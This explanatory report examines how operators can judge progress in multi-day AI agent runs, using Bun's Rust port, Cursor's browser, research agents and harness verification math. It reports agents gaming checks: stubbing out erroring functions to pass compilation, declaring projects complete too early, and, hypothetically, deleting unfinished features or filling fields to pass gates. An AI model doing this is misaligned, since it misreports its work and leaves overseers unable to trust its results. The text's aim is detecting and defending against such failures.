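Sumner wanted to move Bun to Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes. The old version had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. He first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to map Zig patterns to Rust, and tried the method on three files. He then ran about 50 workflows, which are scripted loops of agent tasks, with up to 64 agents at once. One agent wrote a piece of code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied their corrections.

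At its peak, this process produced about 1,300 lines a minute, and Sumner notes that none of the code worked yet. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the writing stage at about two days, so most of the run went into making the code work.

The first measure of that work was the number of compiler errors. It rose to about 16,000 when the agents made progress by untangling circular dependencies in the program, which had been hiding the errors. The count could also fall without progress. When Sumner asked for everything to compile, some agents replaced the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which removed the features along with the errors. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

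Bun's existing test suite then provided a better measure. The tests are in TypeScript, so they could run on the Rust version without translation. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests in 4,174 files. Within two days of the first full run on the project's automated test service, the number of failing files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, after the suite had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He reports that the agents did not skip or delete any tests, and that he checked by hand that the tests were running.

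Even this suite missed some regressions (features that used to work and then broke). Sumner lists 19, all since fixed. In one, an agent translated a Zig check into a Rust check that looks almost the same but that the compiler leaves out of release builds. The check contained a necessary step, so the feature worked in debug builds but broke in the released program. In another, a temporary value that an agent had left for a later phase cut the number of filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit.

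Willison (2026) searched the Claude Code program on his own computer and found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun, which confirms Sumner's claim that Claude Code now ships with the Rust version. Sumner's other claims, including that the new version fixes 128 old bugs, rest on his own account.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows, reading their output and having Claude change the loops when something went wrong. The run is therefore evidence of what agents can do with a strong test suite and close expert supervision, but not of how they would have done unattended.

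### The dispute over Cursor's browser

In January, Lin reported that hundreds of agents had worked for almost a week on a browser called FastRender and were "making real progress on ambitious projects". The post included a video of the browser and a link to the code, but no build instructions and no version known to work.

Two days later, a pseudonymous developer tried to build the browser. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that the build failed with 34 errors, that none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly, and that the project had merged recent pull requests while its automated checks were failing.

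This is good evidence that the published code did not build at the time. It is much weaker evidence that the code had never built, because 100 commits are only about a third of one percent of the nearly 30,000 the project had a week later. Lin had also chosen to let agents commit code with errors. In a later post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, he explains that when every commit had to be correct, one small mistake could stop the whole system while many agents tried to fix it at once. He describes the error rate once errors were allowed as small and stable, but gives no measurements of it.

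Other people soon saw the browser running. In a trial reposted as Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), the Google homepage looked mostly right, with badly styled buttons and a huge stray icon. Willison's *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (23 January 2026) described a demonstration in which Lin loaded pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN. The pages were usable but slow, and JavaScript was switched off because the agents had not finished that part. These tests show that a later version could display real pages, but not that the agents had a working version when Lin published his first post.

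During the run, the agents could check their work against the Rust compiler and the text of the web standards. In an earlier stage, they also compared screenshots with a reference image. A judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Browsers also have public conformance suites, which test whether a browser follows the standards, and Willison had predicted that these would make such a project much easier. Lin reports no score from one in either post. The browser could have had a progress signal much like the compiler's, so the task did not require the public evidence to be this weak.

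Willison's article also includes a screenshot of the control panel for a later run. After almost 46 hours, the panel showed 9 planning agents, 111 tasks in progress, 232 tasks done and more than 13 billion tokens. A task counts as done when the agent working on it finishes, and the panel does not show whether web pages now display better.

In *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026), Software Improvement Group, which sells code-analysis tools, examined the structure of the browser's code and rated it 1.3 out of 5 for ease of maintenance. That rating is among the worst 5% of systems the company sees, and it estimated that changes would take about four times as long as in well-kept code. The company did not run conformance tests, so its rating doesn't measure how well the browser works. Lin presented the project as an experiment, which makes poor structure less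 surprising, but the rating matters for progress because later work has to build on that code.

The developer who had criticised the project then built a much smaller browser with a single agent. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that it took three days and 20,000 lines of code to display pages with HTML and CSS, and that FastRender has about 1.6 million lines. Line counts are clearly no guide to how close either project was to a working browser, though the smaller browser isn't necessarily 80 times more efficient, because the two don't have the same features.

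Lin told Willison that people could stop the agents during a run but not redirect them. Between runs, Lin and his colleagues changed both the harness and the instructions. For example, agents told to build from scratch had brought in outside libraries, so a later run began with a list of forbidden ones.

### Research questions without an answer key

Kirgis and colleagues tested an agent on work that has no test suite. They took research questions from two papers that had been submitted to the AI conference NeurIPS but were not yet public, with their authors' permission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data that a prediction model for tables is meant to handle. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days per question to write a paper good enough for a top conference.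 The original authors then reviewed the results.

The agents did all of the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a change in the data and, when they failed, concluded that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed its paper, called this a huge leap from a handful of examples.

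While the agents worked, a separate agent reviewed each draft as if for the conference. In about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. But the agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

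A reviewer that always rejects is little help in measuring progress, even if every rejection is correct, because improved and unimproved drafts get the same verdict. Kirgis and colleagues also had no good papers in the test, so they could not tell whether the reviewing agent recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

Some of the work may still count as progress. Both reviewers found some minor results interesting, and one result, about how narrow training affects a model's wider behaviour, was unexpected. Judging the runs only by whether the papers were acceptable would miss these results.

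The humans fixed a fault in the harness, extended the deadline by 24 hours and asked for clearer writing, but they did not suggest research ideas. Kirgis and colleagues later gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness and saw similar failures. Their evidence is still limited to two papers, the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and newer models may do better. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon start improving itself uncontrollably.

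### Why some runs had a clear signal

The compiler and Bun projects both had a standard for correct behaviour before the agents began. C programs have known results, and GCC could supply a working version of almost any part the agents had not finished. Bun had its old code and a test suite that took years to build. In both projects, the work could also be tested with thousands of small checks, which showed partial progress and gave each agent something specific to fix.

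Neither research question had a check comparable to GCC. The original papers existed, but comparing an agent's draft with one of them would not have been a reliable test, because a good paper can answer the same question differently. The acceptance condition was that experts find the work convincing, and they read it only after the run had ended.

It was also hard to tell whether the agents had gained usable knowledge. Ruling out an idea can be progress, as it was for the failed web service in the debugging example. But the research agents often rejected ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and an experiment too small to detect an effect cannot rule it out. Each rejection looked like progress in the research log, although the agent might have been discarding the best approach.

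The two successes are therefore mainly evidence about rebuilding something that already exists. Anthropic reports that its developers used similar methods to translate ten other code packages in a month, and such projects also have an old version to compare against. A team that asks agents to design a new product may be closer to the position of Kirgis and colleagues.

### What goes wrong over several days

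A language model can only read a limited amount of context, so on a long run the harness has to summarise earlier work or start new sessions, which loses details. The research agents acknowledged their instructions at the start and later ignored several of them. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and one agent never used the paid review it had been given. A harness fault also forced 14 resets in one run and 5 in the other, but the two papers had much the same weaknesses, so the resets were probably not the main cause of them.

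Agents also managed time and money badly. In one of the research runs, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents running Opus 4.8 left more than half of their model budget unspent, while GPT-5.6 Sol spent nearly all of the same budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Carlini saw agents run tests for hours, so he gave them an option to run a sample of 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could recognise when it had broken something, and the different agents' samples together covered the whole suite.

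As a program grows, new work is more likely to damage old work. Near the end of the compiler project, new features often broke existing ones. Carlini added automatic checks to stop this, but further fixes continued to cause damage, and he concluded that the project had nearly reached the limit of the model's ability. For an operator, the useful quantity is

net gain = tests that newly pass − tests that newly fail

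If agents repair 40 tests in a day and break 38 others, the net gain is two, but the trace would show as much activity as if they had broken none. A stable total of passing tests can hide the same problem, so it is worth recording both repairs and breakages.

However, a plateau doesn't always mean the agents are stuck. In a later Cursor run, agents badly broke the browser by splitting its code into many separate packages, but Lin reports that they had it working again within a few days.

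Running agents in parallel adds further problems. When the 16 compiler agents worked on the same kernel bug, each could have produced a normal trace of edits and tests, although together they were doing little more than one agent could. In the Bun port, agents sharing a folder ran Git commands that hid or discarded each other's uncommitted work, and Sumner had to forbid those commands. Cursor first let agents claim tasks in a shared file, but they held their locks so long that 20 agents achieved about as much as two or three. When Lin removed the locks, agents avoided difficult tasks, made small, safe changes, and worked for long periods without progress.

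Comparing agents' traces can reveal some of this waste, such as several agents editing the same lines. It is harder to detect that all the agents have avoided the main problem.

### How harnesses record progress, and who can change the record

New sessions need some record of what earlier ones did. Operators may use the same record to follow the run, so its value as evidence depends on who writes it:

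| Record | Who writes it | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| progress file or handover note | the agents | what an agent believed it had done |
| task claim | the agents | which task an agent said it was working on |
| version history | the agents, through Git | which changes exist and in what order agents committed them |
| test results | a separate test service | which checks a particular version passed |

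Carlini told his agents to keep progress files up to date, and they often added lists of approaches that had failed. At Cursor, agents regularly rewrite their notes instead of adding to the end, so that old information doesn't build up. When an agent finishes a task, it also sends a handover note with its findings and concerns to the agent that assigned the task. Such notes can keep the next session from repeating a mistake. But they are an agent's own reports, and a false claim in one can mislead every session that reads it.

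Carlini's agents claim a task by creating a small text file named after it, and delete the file when they finish. If two agents claim the same task, Git forces the second to choose another. This prevents some duplicate work, but a deleted file doesn't mean that the task succeeded.

Version history is more useful to outsiders, because anyone with a copy can test old commits. This let the Cursor critic check 100 versions of the browser without the company's help.

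A harness can also keep a list of the features that the finished program needs, each marked as passing or failing. Each mark is as reliable as the test behind it if only a separate test service can change it, but if the agent can change it, the mark is just the agent's claim. The list also needs protection from deletions, because an agent that has completed 150 of 200 features could raise its completion rate from 75% to about 94% by deleting 40 of the unfinished ones. Sumner's check that no tests had been skipped or deleted guarded against the same trick.

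Cursor originally had the judge agent decide when the whole project was finished, then removed the judge because the other agents seemed good enough at following instructions to the end. In the new design, the lead agent had to plan, assign and review the work as well as decide when to stop, and it sometimes declared the project complete too early. In the final design, planning agents do no coding, and they keep receiving handover notes after they consider their part done, so they can reopen the work if a note reveals a problem.

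## What evidence would be enough to judge a long run?

Unlike the compiler and Bun projects, most long tasks don't come with a standard for correct behaviour, so the operator has to write one. It is best written before the run starts, because a standard written afterwards can easily be fitted to whatever the agent has done.

### A record for each milestone

Suppose a museum asks an agent to move its catalogue from an old database to a new one, one department at a time. The work takes several days, and each department is a milestone. For ceramics, the operator could write down:

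| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the condition? | All 6,200 ceramics records are in the new database, with the same field values as in the old one. |
| Which source shows it? | A script compares the new database with a saved copy of the old one. |
| Who can write to that source? | The agent can edit the new database, but not the saved copy, the script or its results. |
| How fresh is it? | The script runs when the agent claims the milestone, and again after any later change to these records. |
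| What does it cover? | It covers text fields, but not photographs. |
| How often is it wrong? | It passed 2 of 40 batches with planted errors and failed 5 of 100 correct batches. |

A pass is therefore no evidence about the photographs, which need their own check. In the last row, the false-accept and false-reject rates are both 5%.

Operators need to know how often a check rejects good work and how often it accepts bad work, because a faulty check can make a working agent look stuck. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which tests whether agents can revive old software, reports 28 defects in its own checks. Of these, 24 rejected good work and two accepted bad work, and in all but one case the researchers had first blamed the model. In *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests checks written by language models, checks that reject everything produced 88–96% of each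 model's false rejections. Running a new check on one example of known good work would expose any that reject everything.

### How Bounded Loops decides that work is done

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a harness that ignores an agent's claim to have finished when it records whether the work is done. Each step has an agent, a gate that checks the agent's work, and a limit on attempts. The agent can edit the files in its workspace, except for a protected list that includes the gate's code and reference data. After each attempt, the gate reads the files but not the agent's account of them, and returns "pass", "reject" or "could not judge". A pass completes the step. After a rejection, the agent tries again if it has attempts left.

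A gate may return "could not judge" only if someone called it incorrectly or a protected file is missing or unreadable. An unreadable file produced by the agent counts as bad work. Before Bhardwaj and colleagues enforced this rule, their error counts excluded 84 of 233 test cases as "could not judge", which made the gates look perfect.

Several steps can form a graph, in which a failure in a later step may send work back to an earlier one. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that such a run stops, and that

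total attempts ≤ (R + 1) · (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

where *m* is the number of attempts allowed for each step and *R* is the number of times the run may send work back. With three steps of five attempts each and R = 2, the limit is 45. The proof assumes that every single attempt and check ends, and that the run isn't waiting for a person's approval. R has to be one limit for the whole run, since two steps with separate limits could keep sending work back to each other.

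They also prove that a run can report completion only if its log records that every step passed a gate. Each log entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so an outsider can detect most later edits. Someone able to rewrite the whole log could still forge it, so the operator should keep a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere.

Neither theorem shows that the work is good. One gate from Bhardwaj and colleagues checked a set of accounts by testing that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category. An empty file meets both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting the accounts. The team found 47 defects in gates it had already reviewed and released.

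The researchers found flaws in the gates by altering correct work in ways known to break it and running the gates on the results. After repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 broken versions, but the researchers had used those same versions to make the repairs. They then left the gates unchanged and tried a new kind of alteration, which kept a document's structure and removed its content. The gates accepted 14 of 60 (23.3%), including a data processing agreement with all its headings and no text beneath them. A false-accept rate therefore applies only to the kinds of error someone has tested, so an operator should keep trying new ones.

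Retries increase the risk. If a gate accepts a share α of bad attempts and the agent makes *m* different bad attempts, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − α)^m

when the gate's errors are independent. With α at 5% and ten attempts, this is 40%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this effect in code generation, where false positives rose with the number of attempts, sharply for Llama 3.1 70B and more gradually for some other models.

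When no program can fully test a requirement, an operator can add a model judge as another gate that the work must pass. Even a poor judge can't increase false accepts, because the work must still pass the original gate, but it can increase false rejects.

### The kinds of evidence compared

The error rates below come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Most come from studies described in earlier sections.

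| Evidence | What it covers | Who can write to it | When it arrives | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | activity, cost and errors | the harness, but the agent's actions shape it | at once | 80% (step-count monitor) | 5% (its target) |
| Self-report | whatever the agent mentions | the agent | at once | 0% (GPT-6 Astra, mid-task) to 53% (incomplete file reviews) | 52% (GPT-6 Astra, after completion) |
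| Trace-reading judge | what the trace contains | the judge, but the agent's wording can sway it | minutes | 0% (skipped steps) to 40% (sign-up pages) | 0% to 37% (same studies) |
| State check | the conditions it queries | a process outside the agent's control | minutes, once the change has settled | 0 of 209, then 14 of 60 (Bhardwaj and colleagues) | 0 of 62, then 0 of 35 |
| Held-out test | the cases it tries | the test's authors | minutes to hours | no rate, but tests too lenient in 9% of SWE-bench Pro tasks | no rate, but valid patches failed on 1 of 27 issues (METR) |
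| Merge | what the reviewers examined | maintainers | hours to weeks | no figure | 32% of human patches merged earlier (METR) |
| Later use | effects on users | users and their systems | weeks to months | no figure | no figure |

Merges and later use, the two rows without a false-accept figure, are also the only rows that bear directly on whether the work is worth having. They lack the figure because researchers can't plant a feature they know nobody will want, the way they can plant a known error in a file.

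Even the published rates depend on which judgments are treated as correct. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compared the verifiers built into several benchmarks with a stronger one, and found that the built-in verifiers passed more than 20% of the runs the stronger one failed. It also re-examined 30 runs that human annotators had labelled successful in another benchmark, and judged eight to be failures.

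### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change an operator's mind. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, and

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if real) / P(evidence if unreal)

Suppose 60% of the museum agent's claimed milestones are real. Telemetry looks healthy, with no errors or loops and a normal cost, for 95% of the real milestones and 85% of the false ones. The comparison script passes 95% of the real milestones and 5% of the false ones.

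| Evidence | Seen if real | Seen if unreal | Chance that the milestone is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| none beyond the claim | – | – | 60% |
| healthy telemetry | 95% | 85% | 63% |
| unhealthy telemetry | 5% | 15% | 33% |
| script passes | 95% | 5% | 97% |
| script fails | 5% | 95% | 7% |

Of 100 claims, 60 are real and 40 are not. Telemetry looks healthy for 57 of the real claims and 34 of the others, so 63% of the claims with healthy telemetry are real. The script passes 57 of the real claims but only two of the others, so 97% of the claims it passes are real. Healthy telemetry raises the share of real claims only from 60% to 63% because it is nearly as common when the work is wrong. Unhealthy telemetry is much more informative because it is three times as common when the work is wrong, but it is rare.

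The 97% figure assumes that the 60% fits this kind of work, that the agent had one attempt, and that its errors resemble the planted ones. It also assumes a false-accept rate of 5%, but a script with a true rate of 15% could also pass only two of 40 planted errors. The figure would fall to 90% at a rate of 15%, and to 86% at the 23.3% that Bhardwaj and colleagues found with new errors.

### Why agreement can mislead

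The operator can multiply the odds again for each new signal only if the signals' errors are independent. Suppose three judges read the same trace, and each approves 80% of real milestones and 40% of unreal ones. One approval doubles the odds, which raises the chance that a milestone is real from 60% to 75%. Three independent approvals would multiply the odds by eight and raise the chance to 92%. But if all three judges react to the same confident closing message and always agree, the chance stays at 75% after three approvals.

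For a new signal B that arrives after a signal A, the correct multiplier is

P(B if real and A) / P(B if unreal and A)

An operator can estimate this only from past milestones where both signals and the true outcome are known.

Judges share many errors in practice. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one short text follows from another, and used the majority answer of 100 people as the correct one. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

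n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.391, the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. When they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, and the best single judge scored 71.8%.

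People also disagree about many of these texts, so the figures may not apply to clearer questions. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar loss on other data, where ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and using different model families did not remove the loss. *VeriHarness* (2026), which compares repeated attempts at long tasks, reports that disagreement often revealed a correct alternative and that consensus could hide an error. An operator may therefore learn more by investigating a disagreement than by counting approvals.

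A gate written by a model can have the same problem. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that their agent can't edit its gate, but if one model wrote both the work and the gate, the same case may be missing from both.

### What random audits show

An operator can test the accepted milestones directly by choosing some at random and having a person examine them thoroughly. If a share *f* of accepted milestones is false, the chance of finding none in *n* audits is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

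f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 30 audits find no false milestones, the upper bound on the share of milestones that are false is about 9.5%. If the true share were higher, 30 clean audits would occur less than 5% of the time. One false milestone in 30 would raise the bound to about 15%, and lowering it to 1% would take 299 clean audits.

This calculation assumes that the operator draws the 30 milestones at random from all accepted ones, since 30 from one easy department would be weak evidence about the others. It also assumes that the auditor catches every false milestone. If auditors miss a fifth of them, the bound rises to about 12%. The result applies only to the model, harness and kind of work that the audits covered.

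The operator also has to fix the sample size in advance. An operator who checks the results after every audit and stops when they seem good enough needs a wider bound. In *Bounded Loops*, allowing a reader to check the results at any time raised one upper bound on the false-accept rate from 6.6% to 19.2%.

Audits of accepted milestones estimate what share of them are false (3.4% in the museum example). They don't measure the script's false-accept rate, which is the share of false milestones it accepts (5% in the same example). To measure that rate, the operator also has to audit rejected milestones or plant errors.

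### How often to check

Frequent checks cost money, but rare checks let an agent build on a mistake for longer. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, calculate the best interval for a simple case. Each step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. A check is always right and costs as much as *c* steps, and if it fails, the agent redoes everything since the last successful check. Checking every *k* steps then costs

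(1 + c/k) / (1 − ε)^k

for each step of accepted work. When errors are rare and checks are cheap relative to 1/ε, the cheapest interval is about √(c/ε).

Suppose a step is one batch of museum records, 1% of batches go wrong, and a check takes as much work as four batches. The square-root rule gives an interval of 20 batches, and the exact answer is 18. With a check every 18 batches, each accepted batch takes 1.46 times as much work as it would without checks or errors. The figure is 5.05 times with a check after every batch and 2.84 times with a check every 100 batches.

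Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic steps, where the model made an error in about 4.9% of steps. They counted each check as equal to 1, 4 or 16 steps of work, and the formula correctly predicted which of the tested intervals would need the least total work (4, 8 and 16 steps, respectively). But a program did the checking perfectly, and error rates varied widely between steps, although the formula assumes they are constant. Real agents can sometimes repair a mistake without starting again, which favours longer intervals between checks. An action that can't be undone needs a check beforehand, whatever interval the formula gives.

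The same logic applies to people's time. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often a user should confirm an agent's work on a 16-step task. In this model, the user should confirm nearly every step if each step is right at most 70% of the time, but only once, at the end, if each step is right 99% of the time. But checking more often helps little if the verifier is weak. In *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025), an agent's score on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, rose from 21.7 to 23.4 with a check at the end, and to 24.3 with a check every five steps.

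### Whether to continue, stop or ask

A check is worth running only if its result could change what happens next. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) works this out for an agent that may rely on a stored memory, and the same calculation applies to checking milestones.

Suppose that building on a false ceramics milestone would waste €1,000 of work, and asking a curator to settle the matter costs €200. If the operator continues without checking, the expected loss is 40% of €1,000, or €400, so it is better to ask the curator. With the script, the operator can continue after a pass and ask only after a failure:

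0.59 × €34 + 0.41 × €200 ≈ €102

The €34 is the 3.4% chance that a passed milestone is false, times €1,000. The script is therefore worth up to €98 compared with always asking. Telemetry is worth nothing for this decision, because asking is cheaper whether or not telemetry looks healthy. If a false milestone would waste only €50, the script would also be worth nothing, because the operator should continue even after a failure.

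This suggests some rules. An agent should continue when its work has just passed an independent check. It should ask a person if the check could not reach a verdict, if good sources disagree, or if the next action is irreversible and its conditions are uncertain. It should stop when its budget runs out, or when the expected gain from more work is smaller than its cost.

That gain is hard to estimate even when a program seems finished. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, studied about 6,000 coding runs and found that agents often continued long after their own tests had passed. In one harness, Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands on average, which made up 42% of those runs' costs. In 80–87% of those runs, it then submitted the same code. Stopping once the same code had passed twice saved 23% in a repeat of the experiment but lowered the share of issues solved by 1.0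 percentage point, and the test could not rule out a loss of more than two points.

They express the change in the share of issues solved as

ΔQ = −r · u · δ

where *r* is the share of runs that the rule stops, *u* is the share of those in which the agent would have changed the code later, and δ is the share of those changes that repair the code minus the share that break it. An operator can measure *r* and *u* from records of complete runs, including the code after each step. But δ requires hidden tests, and its sign can vary. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more code than they repaired, so stopping early improved the result.

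An operator who repeatedly checks a score during a run has many chances to stop a good run by mistake. *E-valuator* (2025) addresses this with a sequential test designed to keep the overall false-alarm rate across those checks below a chosen limit.

### Research, slow outcomes and milestones that become targets

In research, a separate process can check whether an experiment ran, whether repeating it gives the same result, and whether it was large enough to rule out an idea. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of working, and if it doesn't work, the experiment will find no effect 95% of the time. If the experiment would detect a real effect only 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance that the idea works to 42%. If it would detect a real effect 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 10% and is much better evidence for abandoning the idea.

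A reviewer can also try to refute proofs and arguments. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) used a second model to attack the first model's claims, and treats a claim's survival as evidence but not proof, because both models may accept the same flawed step. An expert still has to judge whether a finding matters. An operator can ask for that judgment during the run, while it can still change the work, and include some papers known to be good to check that the reviewer doesn't reject everything.

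When an outcome takes months to appear, the operator can treat the milestone as provisional and set a date to check it again. The museum, for example, may discover missing records only when curators need them. Until a milestone is rechecked, the operator should limit how much work depends on it. If five milestones each have a 97% chance of being real and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are real is only about 86%. Once the outcomes are known, the operator can also estimate how often the earlier checks were wrong.

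A milestone can also stop being good evidence once the agent works towards it. If the script requires every field to contain text, an agent could fill the blanks with "unknown". *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) describes how, when an imperfect verifier guides repeated repairs, the share of work that passes can keep rising while the share that is valid peaks and then falls. Its rule allows another repair only if the expected gain in valid work exceeds a set threshold. The operator can't determine that gain from the verifier's pass rate, but can estimate it with checks that give the agent no feedback.

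### Telemetry as a trigger for costly checks

Telemetry is weak evidence that work is good, but it takes few resources to collect and is available immediately, so it can help the operator decide when to run a better check. In the museum example, telemetry looks unhealthy for nine of every 100 claimed milestones, and six of those nine are unreal. If the operator runs a check when telemetry looks unhealthy, the milestone being checked is unreal 67% of the time, compared with 40% for a milestone chosen at random.

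*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) found that checks triggered by events in a run cost less than checks every three, five or seven steps on both OSWorld and WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks. The event-triggered checks were also notably more accurate on WebArena. A trained detector chose the events, so simpler rules may do less well.

During a long run, telemetry can prompt extra checks between milestones. Useful triggers include repeated calls, a sudden rise in cost, a timeout on a write, a mass deletion, an edit to a test file, and an unusually long time since the last confirmed milestone. But 34 of the 40 false milestones in the example have healthy telemetry, so an operator who checked only after an alarm would miss most of them. Each milestone therefore needs its own check before other work depends on it, even if telemetry looks healthy. A few randomly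 timed checks when no trigger has fired would show how many problems the triggers miss.
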